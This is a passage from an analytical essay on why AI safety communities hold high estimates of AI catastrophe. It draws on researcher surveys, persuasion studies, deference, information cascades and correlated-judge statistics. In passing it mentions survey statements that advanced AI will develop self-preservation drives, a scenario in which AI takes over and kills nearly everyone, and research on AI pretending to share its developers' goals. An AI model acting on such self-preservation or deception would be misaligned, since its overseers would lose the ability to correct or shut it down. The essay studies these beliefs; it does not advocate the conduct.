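| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
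| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers disagreed sharply with the others about whether the off switch would work, but only slightly about whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether people could stop a misbehaving system rather than how it would behave. But the safety researchers' average rating for every statement, including the other five, is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them gave ratings.

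Across the whole sample, the answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people might be unable to control. They expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

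Field also asked how well people knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. According to the survey's abstract, 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results that figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and about one in six knew a little about it.

People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But some of the links were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

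Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. That would mean people become worried because the research persuades them, but there are other explanations for the link between knowledge and worry. An ERA fellow may have become worried when she understood instrumental convergence, but she may also have applied because she was already worried, or adopted her colleagues' worry along with their vocabulary. Field measured worry and knowledge at the same time, so the fellow's answers would be the same in each case.

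A fourth possibility is that the link comes partly from who replied to the survey. Sceptics who know the safety literature well and are tired of it might have deleted the email, which would make people who know the literature look more worried than they are.

Field's survey asked about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. The idea gives no reason to expect a catastrophe, but people who know the phrase have probably read a lot of rationalist writing. If knowing it predicted worry as well as knowing about instrumental convergence does, contact with the community would look more important than the instrumental convergence argument. Only 8% of respondents, about nine people, knew the idea well or fairly well, so the sample is too small for a good test.

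Field ran one experiment, in which respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology. They were by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wrote mainly about technologies other than AI; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who vividly described the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the three warnings had about the same effect as the *Wired* article.

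This could equally mean that experts' views are hard to shift, that five minutes of reading is too little to shift them, or that 87 people divided among four passages are too few to reveal a modest effect.

### What happens when outsiders hear the case?

Vael Gates gave researchers much more exposure to arguments about AI risk, interviewing 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. The first argument Gates put to them was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment, so they can't have been repeating a view picked up from people who work on it.

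Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those who had said during the interview that they were changing their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect.

This is some of the best available evidence for persuasion. Most of these researchers had no worried colleagues to please and went back to their usual work after the call, so an effect due only to politeness should have faded by the summer.

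Gates's evidence has serious gaps, however. Gates didn't ask for a probability before and after, and "a lasting effect" could mean anything from new alarm to a mild interest in the subject. The researchers were also reporting back to the person who had tried to interest them in it. Finally, no comparison group heard the opposing case for an hour. A good advocate for the view that AI is controllable might have had a lasting effect on half of the listeners too.

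Gates found that researchers who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. Field found the same ambiguous pattern. Gates also found more sympathy for the arguments among researchers at higher-ranked universities and those with a higher h-index, a measure of how often a researcher's work is cited. This counts against the idea that the arguments appeal mainly to people who don't understand machine learning. But Field's most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts than the others. Both samples were small, so neither result deserves much weight.

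Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appeal to outsiders, published as *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*. About 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine-learning conferences went through the same eight pieces and rated each for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers, and rated a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on the argument in his six-premise report came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard.

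Gates and Burns thought Carlsmith's and Cotra's pieces were excellent, and said that effective altruists generally liked them. The AI researchers repeatedly complained that the materials were too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fear, and offered too little empirical evidence. So the arguments that people in the community find strongest may seem weak to the outsiders it most wants to convince.

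Selection would explain this. If an abstract argument about future systems appeals to only a minority of researchers, that minority will join the community and recommend it to others. But the researchers may also have disliked a sound argument because its style was unfamiliar, and the best-liked pieces were perhaps easier to agree with because they claimed less. A commenter pointed out that Carlsmith and Cotra were the most direct about existential risk, and suggested asking how much each piece had changed readers' estimates. The study doesn't show this, because it measured only whether readers liked and agreed with each piece.

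### Selection among arguments

Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, argued that selection affects which arguments exist as well as who joins the community. In this account, a small, intelligent community has spent years looking for reasons to worry about AGI, and no comparable community has spent as long looking for reasons not to. People who hear the case for worry and think it is nonsense rarely devote a career to refuting it.

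If so, someone who reads everything available and weighs it fairly could still end up too worried. In a discussion included in Sempere's post, a member of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on attacking it, so the defenders have a prepared answer to every common objection and can honestly feel that they are winning the argument. This doesn't show that they are wrong. The same forecaster recalled that defenders of evolution, who were right, had built up similar resources against creationism.

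Other people on the Effective Altruism Forum have discussed a related filter that works even when nobody is trying to recruit. Suppose that the case for catastrophe has five steps, and that a fifth of the people who reach each step reject it and stop reading. Of 1,000 people who start, 410 reach the last step and 328 accept it. The case has then convinced 80% of the people who heard all of it, but only about a third of those who started. Whichever step a sceptic rejected, four out of five people who considered that step accepted it. The believers would have good reason to feel that informed people agree with them and that each critic has made an odd mistake.

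Whether the five steps were right or wrong, this could explain why Field and Gates both found that people who had encountered AI safety were more sympathetic to it.

Sempere also suspected conformity. He found it suspicious that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often become more worried. He had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people, and thought that isolating people from their normal lives makes them more receptive to new ideas, right or wrong. He quoted a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran the camp until 2019, as saying that the center's workshops had a partly hidden aim of making people scared of AI in a particular way. An ESPR instructor told Sempere that the camp had since tried to fix these problems. A commenter who had been to two of the center's workshops said that neither had seemed dishonest.

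The same commenter gave the fullest reply to the argument about selection. The commenter thought people had put plenty of effort into finding arguments against AI risk, though much of it was shallow. An imbalance in effort also matters less now that the field is older, the commenter argued, because a side that works ten times as hard has a big advantage in finding the tenth argument but not the thousandth, when both sides have already found most of the arguments. The commenter added that rationalists and effective altruists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do. In the commenter's experience, the wider culture puts more pressure on people to dismiss the danger as science fiction than the community puts on them to accept it.

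The point about the age of the field is only partly convincing. Sempere noted that many early arguments assumed AI systems quite unlike the neural networks companies later built, and he wasn't sure which of the old concerns still applied. If the technology has changed that much, people had to start looking for good objections again fairly recently. The commenter thought neural networks made the danger worse, because developers understand and control so little of what goes on inside them. That may be true, but the claim is newer, so sceptics have had less time to examine it. The imbalance has probably shrunk since 2023, as academics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the sceptical case at length.

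Sempere's argument lowers extreme estimates much more than moderate ones. He thought that 70% or 80% was probably wrong, and described meeting someone at an effective altruist social event who put the probability of doom by 2070 at 96%. But his own estimate, after these discounts, was around 10%, twice the median that AI Impacts found among published researchers.

### A study that could separate the explanations

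Surveys of effective altruists come closest to following the same people over time. *Have EA priorities changed over time* matched 184 people who answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys of the movement, and found evidence that members were moving away from global poverty as their top cause. These people had already joined, so selection into the movement can't explain the shift. But people who lost interest in the movement would have been less likely to fill in the second survey, and the question was about causes rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

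Later surveys are again ambiguous about cause and effect. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that engagement with the movement is by far the strongest predictor of members' priorities. Members may become more longtermist as they get more involved, or less longtermist members may never get very involved.

Better data may already exist. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, one organiser offered to privately share two surveys, one of attitudes before and after an event called the Alignment Jam and one that asked 70 people what had convinced them of the risk. No published study seems to have followed people who left the community, although their estimates would best distinguish persuasion from conformity.

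In a proper study, researchers would ask all the students applying to an oversubscribed AI safety programme for their p(doom), specifying the outcome and the date, and then allocate the places by lottery. Winners and losers would have been equally worried when they applied, so if the winners' estimates were higher than the losers' a year later, the programme must have caused the difference. If there were no difference, the best explanation for the worry in such programmes would be that worried people are more likely to join them.

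The lottery would need to assign applicants to four groups to separate the effects of persuasion and conformity. The first group would study the best arguments on both sides at home, without meeting anyone from the community. The second would spend the same amount of time working with members on an unrelated technical project, and would learn what the members believe but not why. The third would do both, as in a normal programme, and the fourth would do neither. If persuasion raises risk estimates, they should rise in the first group, and if conformity does, they should rise in the second.

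*Just the Facts* (2026) shows that an experiment can separate the causes of persuasion in this way. It used conversations with an AI to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, only 5.7% of those who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version. Halving the length of the conversation made no clear difference, and neither did warning people that the AI would try to persuade them. Evidence therefore seems to have caused most of the change in those beliefs. The same might not be true of AI risk, where there are far fewer established facts to cite.

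If the reading list only reflects existing writing, it will reproduce any imbalance in the effort put into each side. To address Sempere's concern, the researchers could also pay a team of able sceptics to spend a year developing the best case against catastrophe, then test whether the risk estimates of applicants who read it fall by as much as other applicants' estimates rise.

Researchers would also have to keep asking people for their estimates over several years, including those who had left for other work. An outside organisation should collect the answers, so that nobody feels watched by a future employer. If former members' estimates stayed high even when they worked with colleagues who had never heard of LessWrong, conformity would be an unlikely explanation.

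The main obstacle is sample size. If estimates varied as much as they did at the Summit, a study would need around 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. All four groups together would require nearly 1,500 people, almost three times as many as MATS has ever trained.

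## Do members judge for themselves or defer to one another?

People who defer often know they are doing it. Someone who can't judge when powerful AI will arrive may sensibly adopt the estimate of a friend who has studied the question for years. But if she passes the estimate on as her own, anyone who hears it from both of them will count one opinion as two.

### Two kinds of belief

Rationalists and effective altruists have terms for two kinds of belief a member might report. Her independent impression is what she would believe from the arguments and evidence alone. It can take account of other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. Her all-things-considered belief also gives weight to what other people think and how reliable they seem.

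Suppose three hikers reach a fork and each studies the map. Leila thinks the hut is to the left. Her two companions, who are better navigators, both think it is to the right, so she defers to them. Her independent impression is still "left", but her all-things-considered belief is "right". When a fourth hiker asks the way, all three say "right". He thinks all three got that answer from the map, but only two did.

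Leila was sensible to take the right-hand path. She only needed to tell the fourth hiker whose judgment she was relying on. The communities usually advise people to act on their all-things-considered beliefs, but to keep track of their independent impressions and say which of the two they are reporting.

The idea of an independent impression, meaning a person's opinion before they factor in everyone else's, is about as old as LessWrong. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces it to Rolf Nelson, a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias who complained in a comment that there was no accepted term for it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts helped revive the idea around 2017, according to the EA Forum. Philosophers have a similar concept, which they call inclination. *Six Roles for Inclination* considers people who accept that the experts are probably right but still feel drawn to their original view,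 and argues that such inclinations can make a group more accurate.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of those who quoted AI timelines (estimates of when powerful AI will arrive) had worked them out for themselves. People might be treating each other's dates as independent evidence when they all came from the same "ten people". Members would then become too confident from hearing the same view many times, and groups of friends would converge on similar dates for no good reason. Clarke suspected that discussions of p(doom) had the same problem.

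One reader of Clarke's post described a kind of deference that is harder to spot. People hear a technical argument from someone they admire and think the argument has convinced them, when they are really trusting the speaker. Clarke admitted to doing this often. The same reader remembered reading the Sequences in 2014 and 2015 and feeling that the case for dangerous AI made sense, while mostly deferring to Yudkowsky because he seemed so much smarter. In a survey, this reader would probably appear to have been persuaded by the arguments.

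A belief adopted from other people can still be correct. Another reader recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach some milestone, although almost none of them could explain why. They had heard the prediction from smart people they knew, and a couple of them traced it to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later.

### Whom they defer to

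In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum told Clarke and a co-author whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each was given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named at least roughly twice as often as anyone ranked lower. Giving extra weight to people's first choices hardly changed the results.

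Members seem to combine independent thinking with heavy reliance on a few people. Clarke and the co-author thought that some of those few held highly correlated views, and grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano into a single Open Philanthropy cluster, which reduces five apparent sources to three. Some of the people named less often may also have been deferring to the same few, in which case the survey understates deference.

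The answer "myself" is also hard to trust, because members admire people who have their own views, which gave respondents a reason to claim one, even to themselves. The survey did not specify how much work a view requires to count as independent. One person who commented on the results said that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had heavily affected their view even when they thought it was their own. Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of people who use the forums. The survey also recorded only whom respondents deferred to, not how much weight they gave each person.

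Most importantly, the survey was about timelines, not p(doom). Suppose Hana thinks AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived, and Omar thinks 30%. Neither has an opinion about when AGI will arrive, so both adopt a friend's estimate of a 50% chance by 2045. Hana's probability of catastrophe by 2045 is then 5%, and Omar's is 15%. If the friend's estimate rises to 80%, Hana's rises to 8% and Omar's to 24%. Omar's estimate is still three times Hana's, but both have risen together by three-fifths, although neither person has learned anything about whether AI is dangerous.

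So deference about timelines could make many people's estimates rise and fall together, but it wouldn't explain why Omar is so much more worried than Hana. It would also matter much less to someone who estimates p(doom) without a deadline.

### How a group locks onto a wrong answer

Deference can mislead a group even when everyone in it reasons perfectly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an information cascade, each person sensibly ignores her own evidence and copies earlier people, because the choices she has seen them make outweigh it.

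In a thought experiment, 101 guests at a party share a bag of 100 balls, which is equally likely to hold 70 red and 30 blue or 70 blue and 30 red. One at a time, each guest draws a ball, looks at it in secret, puts it back and announces which colour she thinks is more common. Her ball is the more common colour 70% of the time. She also hears all the earlier guesses, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, she guesses the colour of her own ball.

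Say the bag is mostly blue, but the first two guests happen to draw red and say "red". The third guest draws blue. She can work out that the others drew red, which makes two red balls against one blue, so she should still think the bag is 70% likely to be mostly red. She says "red". She would have said the same if she had drawn red, so the fourth guest learns nothing from her and is in the same position as she was. Everyone after that says "red", even though about 70% of them drew a blue ball.

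| First two guesses | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Everyone else copies the right answer |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Everyone else copies the wrong answer |
| One of each | 42% | They cancel out, and the third guest is in the first guest's position |

In the last case, the process starts again with the next two guests. By the tenth guest, there is about a 99% chance that a pair has agreed and copying can begin. The copied answer is wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. If each guest had instead written down the colour of their own ball without hearing anyone else, the majority would have been wrong only about once in 77,000 parties.

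The exact chance of a wrong cascade depends on how people break ties. In the original paper, they toss a coin, which hides some of the second person's evidence and raises the chance to about 25%.

A slightly better-informed first speaker can make a group less accurate. Suppose the first guest has unusually good eyesight, and everyone knows that her ball is right 71% of the time. Every later guest will copy her, whatever they draw, so the whole party depends on one ball and is wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call such people fashion leaders. Somebody known to have thought about AI timelines a little longer than everyone else could have the same effect.

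Cascades are also fragile. After 90 guests have said "red", their agreement may come from only two red balls. If the host then shows everyone a single blue ball, the next guest who draws blue will count two of each and say "blue".

But the guests in this model can say only "red" or "blue" and give no reasons, whereas rationalists tend to state p(doom) as an exact number and explain it. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if people can see one another's evidence, a large group will eventually reach the right answer, and that finely graded choices usually prevent cascades as well. If each guest announced a probability, the second guest would say red was 84% likely after two red balls. If the third then drew blue, she would say 70%, and everyone would know what she had drawn. The rationalist habit should therefore protect the communities from cascades better than one-word answers would.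 Choices such as whether to sign a statement or take a job in AI safety are more like the guests' answers.

Exact numbers still mislead people who don't know what went into them. Suppose the third guest hears "70%" and "84%" and treats them as separate pieces of evidence. She multiplies the odds, 7 to 3 and 49 to 9, and gets 343 to 27, or about 93%. But the second guest's 84% already included the first guest's ball, and two red balls justify only 84%. The third guest has therefore counted one ball twice before drawing her own. Clarke thought people were making this mistake about timelines.

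### What social influence does to estimates

Experiments give a more mixed picture than the model. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006 (the answer was 198). The students answered each question five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers.

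Students who saw other people's answers gave increasingly similar answers, but their groups' combined estimates did not become significantly more accurate. They also became more confident than students who saw no one else's answers. The correct answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an official who consulted the group would have found its members agreeing closely on a wrong number.

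When errors are squared, the average person's error equals the error of the group's average plus the variance of the answers, which measures their diversity. Suppose the truth is 10 and two people guess 4 and 12. Their squared errors are 36 and 4, which average 20. The group's average is 8, which has a squared error of 4, and the variance is the other 16. If the two people then compare notes and both settle on 8, the average person's squared error falls from 20 to 4, but the group's average is as wrong as before.

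Influence can therefore help individuals without helping anyone who consults the whole group. Farrell (2011) stressed the gain to individuals in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, a reply to the Zurich experiment. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) responded by warning of "collective tunnel vision". Someone who moves her p(doom) towards her colleagues' average may well improve her estimate, but a minister who has already heard from those colleagues gains nothing by asking her too.

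People may estimate more accurately when they share their reasons and not just their numbers. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that the Zurich students had learned too little about why others had answered as they did. They let groups of 8 to 10 students discuss each question online for 90 seconds. The students' second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice alone did not improve on any. These discussions resemble LessWrong, where people post long arguments, more than a list of bare numbers does. But Gürçay and colleagues measured the accuracy of individuals, so their result doesn't contradict what Lorenz and colleagues found about groups.

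Becker and Brackbill found that people's influence on one another reliably improved a group's estimates in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* notes that influence made estimates worse in centralised networks. The deference survey suggests that the communities' network was fairly centralised, at least on timelines.

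Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) complicated this result in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that no type of network was always best. When a few people's first guesses were far too high, centralised influence tended to help, because giving one person extra weight stopped those guesses from dominating the average. P(doom) estimates are lopsided in much the same way. But in the paper's model, anyone was equally likely to be the influential person, whereas people who became influential on AI risk usually did so by writing about how dangerous AI might be.

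Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) used another model, in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, to show that influence helps a group if the more accurate people have more weight and hurts it if they have less. We can tell which students were more accurate about the number of murders in Switzerland by looking up the answer. Nobody can do that for p(doom), so it is hard to know whether the communities give more weight to the more accurate people.

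### Three likely anchors

An anchor is a number that people start from and then adjust too little. If practitioners anchor on a few published figures, the most likely ones include Toby Ord's estimate of the probability of catastrophe and the forecasts in Cotra's timelines report and the scenario "AI 2027".

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. He later explained this figure as roughly a 50% chance that we create AI more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one in five chance that we then fail to keep control of our future. Many people have since named a figure near 10%, including Hubinger, Nanda and Sempere. But 10% is also the sort of round number people choose when they think a risk is serious but unlikely. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, so if he started from Ord's, he must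 have adjusted it a great deal.

Ord's number explains the highest estimates even less well. The middle half of the answers at the Summit on Existential Security ran from 14% to 50%, all above his 10%, so if Ord influenced those people at all, he probably lowered their estimates. His number also can't explain the published researchers' median of 5%, which was the same in 2016, four years before his book.

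Cotra's report, also from 2020, is more likely to have influenced timelines. She used comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation in a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when companies could afford that much. Her median was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022. People have said that they deferred to her. Her work also influenced at least one well-known risk estimate, Carlsmith's. He wrote that his views on when powerful systems would arrive came partly from Open Philanthropy's investigations, including hers. Averaging her timeline with his therefore counts some of her work twice. But timelines affected only the first of his six premises, and he had to judge for himself whether such systems would be hard to align.

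"AI 2027", published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. In one ending they kill nearly everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control. A detailed story might raise estimates even without new evidence, since AI Impacts got higher answers when its question mentioned how the disaster would happen. "AI 2027" can't have created the high estimates, because safety researchers had already given medians of 20% and 30% in Bensinger's 2021 survey. But it may have helped to spread them, and especially the expectation that AGI would arrive soon.

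### Is it an echo chamber?

Critics often call the communities an echo chamber. Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018) that people use this phrase for two different problems. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear relevant outside voices, perhaps only because they get their news from friends like themselves. In an echo chamber, members do hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. They also trust one another unusually highly, and to belong they must accept certain core beliefs, including those that justify the distrust.

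We can tell a bubble from an echo chamber by how a member responds to a good critic. In a bubble, the critic's argument is new to her and may change her mind. In an echo chamber, she already has a reason to dismiss the critic, and the criticism may strengthen her belief because her friends told her to expect it.

There is fairly good evidence of a bubble in parts of the communities. Gabe had few natural occasions to meet a sceptic between Harvard and OpenAI. The people whom respondents to the deference survey named most often, other than themselves, were all rationalists, effective altruists or close associates. In a comment on Clarke's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller listed subjects that people in AI safety tend to ignore when they think about AGI, such as cognitive science and the history of technology.

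Nguyen also points out that people can surround themselves with agreement by choosing friends who share their views. If a woman picks friends who believe in the Paleo diet, their praise of it should barely raise her confidence, even if each of them discovered it separately. Likewise, someone who joins a safety team partly because her colleagues share her fears shouldn't treat their fears as much further evidence.

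The evidence of an echo chamber is weaker. Miller described what he called "anti-deference". If Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, says that they can't lead to AGI, people who don't take him seriously might respond by expecting AGI even sooner. People in an echo chamber would react this way, but Miller was describing a possibility and gave no data on how common it is. Readers of the deference survey noticed that respondents gave less weight than expected to AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. One reader thought this was right, because the researchers' answers were inconsistent and forecasting AGI isn't their job. The inconsistency is real, and an outsider can check it. Dismissing the same researchers because they work for AI companies, without looking at their answers, would be much closer to what Nguyen means by an echo chamber.

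Effective altruism as a whole also fails Nguyen's test of membership, since only 35% of the members surveyed in 2024 called AI risks a top priority. LessWrong comes closer to meeting it, because its moderators expect newcomers to know the existing arguments before disputing them. Newcomers are still allowed to reach the opposite conclusion, and some people have reached it.

Deferring to insiders isn't necessarily a mistake either. Nguyen gives the example of scientists in other fields who accept climate change because they trust climate specialists. Most have never analysed the data, but their agreement still carries some weight because they are good at recognising whom to trust. The forum users who deferred to Cotra might defend their deference the same way. But climate specialists have made many predictions that other scientists could check, whereas in 2022 nobody could check a forecast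 that transformative AI would arrive around 2040.

### Disagreement inside the communities

The leaders disagree with one another, which we would not expect if members simply copied them. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which explained why he expected AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied that month in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He shared many of Yudkowsky's worries but thought he was far too confident. He also expected AI to improve more gradually, so that researchers could learn from weaker systems and get help from them. The next year he estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of building powerful AI. The two men's estimates still differed, although they had known each other's arguments for years.

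People who defer to leaders can still give widely different estimates if the leaders disagree. If 50 people copied a leader who says 90% and another 50 copied one who says 20%, their estimates would have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, more than the 24 at the Summit, yet the group would contain only two opinions. The Summit's answers weren't split between two figures, but respondents could still have copied a larger number of leaders or adjusted a borrowed number in different directions.

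Insiders have also criticized the argument itself. In a 2018 talk called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?", Ben Garfinkel, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, complained that the case for making AI a priority had received too little careful scrutiny. He developed his objections in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought the classic arguments, including those in Bostrom's book, relied too much on a sudden leap in AI's abilities and treated a system's goals as separate from its abilities, when developers shape both together. He also thought that even if most possible AI designs would seek power, this was weak evidence about the designs engineers would actually choose.

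In "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022), Katja Grace argued that useful AI systems might not pursue goals single-mindedly, that small differences between their values and ours might be harmless, and that greater intelligence might not bring overwhelming power. She also suggested that the standard argument proves too much because it would apply to corporations, which are more capable than any individual and don't share human values exactly, yet haven't destroyed us. A defender of the argument could answer that corporations consist of people and can't think a thousand times faster than their regulators.

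This is hard to reconcile with the idea that doubters have to keep quiet. Both critics kept working on AI risk, and Garfinkel went on to lead the Centre for the Governance of AI. But they could make their criticisms without thinking the risk was negligible, and someone who did think so would have had less reason to stay in the field.

Funders have paid for criticism. A 2022 contest on the Effective Altruism Forum offered $100,000 in prizes for critical work, and Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's timelines report was one of the winners. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six essays that questioned or tested its views on AI. One argued that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AGI soon. Another argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to pretend to share their developers' goals by default. An echo chamber would be unlikely to reward such arguments. But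 insiders chose the winners, and a judge can admire an essay without changing her estimate. A record of the judges' probabilities before and after they read the entries would be better evidence.

The disagreement is also lopsided. Nobody at the Summit gave an estimate below 5%. People close to the communities argue about whether the risk is 10%, 30% or 90%, but few of them argue for 0.1%. This may be because the evidence rules out such a low number, or because people who believe it don't get invited.

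## How much is agreement worth when the judges share a background?

All 59 respondents at the Summit on Existential Security gave at least 5%. That should worry an outsider more than if only one of them had, but how much more depends on how likely they were to make the same mistakes.

### The effective number of judges

When several people estimate something, each person's error is partly her own and may be partly shared by the others. Averaging the estimates removes most of the individual error, because some people are too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce the shared error, however many people answer.

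Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose that *n* judges are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two have the same correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error tells us nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same error. The average of *n* independent judges has an error variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance for one judge. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the group is worth only this many independent judges:

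*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Number of judges | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit (1/*r*) | 20 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between judges makes 100 of them worth about 17 independent ones. At 0.3, a million judges would be worth less than four.

The value of another judge therefore depends heavily on who it is. If the errors of 100 people from one community have a correlation of 0.3, another member adds less than a thousandth of an independent judge. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds a whole one, raising the total from 3.3 to 4.3. But whoever combines the answers has to give the outsider extra weight, because in a plain average of all 101 answers the total would still be about 3.3. Hogarth similarly concluded in 1978 that a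 new expert is more valuable if she lowers the group's average correlation, and that choosing only the most accurate individuals can miss this, as Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*

Real communities don't fit the formula exactly. Karnofsky and Christiano, who lived in the same house, probably shared more assumptions than two strangers who both read LessWrong, and some people have better judgment than others. The formula is still a useful guide to how quickly extra opinions lose value.

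### Why agreement doesn't reveal the correlation

The *r* in the formula is the correlation between people's errors, and we can't work it out from how closely they agree. Two good thermometers at opposite ends of a garden will agree all year because both follow the weather. If the temperature typically varies by 10 degrees and each thermometer has its own error of about 1 degree, their readings have a correlation of 0.99 even though the correlation between their errors is zero.

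Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But these are correlations between the experts' judgments, not between their errors, and sports forecasters agree partly because they all know which teams are good. Using 0.9 as the error correlation would make 100 forecasters equivalent to 1.1 independent ones, which could be far too low.

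People's judgments can also be correlated when they don't think alike. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert takes a weighted average of several cues and adds some random error. The correlation between the cues is especially important. If one person judges the progress of AI from test scores and another from company revenues, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.8, their judgments will have the same correlation, apart from random error. An investment boom that raised both scores and revenues without making AI more dangerous could mislead them both.

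A further difficulty with p(doom) is that nobody knows which estimate the available evidence best supports, so nobody can measure a person's error, which is the gap between that estimate and their own. The spread of answers can't be used to detect an error that everyone shares. Estimates at the Summit had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, and they would have had the same standard deviation if everyone had been 10 points too high.

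How much the attendees' agreement is worth depends on the size of the error they share, which we don't know. If that error is typically about 5 points, *r* is 0.04 and the 59 people are worth about 17 independent ones. If it is about 10 points, they are worth about six. If it is as large as their individual differences, they are worth two. Researchers could get some evidence about *r* by looking for common errors in the attendees' forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's scores on next year's tests. But people could be wrong about test scores and extinction for quite different reasons.

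### Three warnings

The same problem arises when we update a credence. Suppose Ines thinks a danger is 10% likely to be real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A friend warns her about it. She thinks this friend would warn her 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the warning triples her odds.

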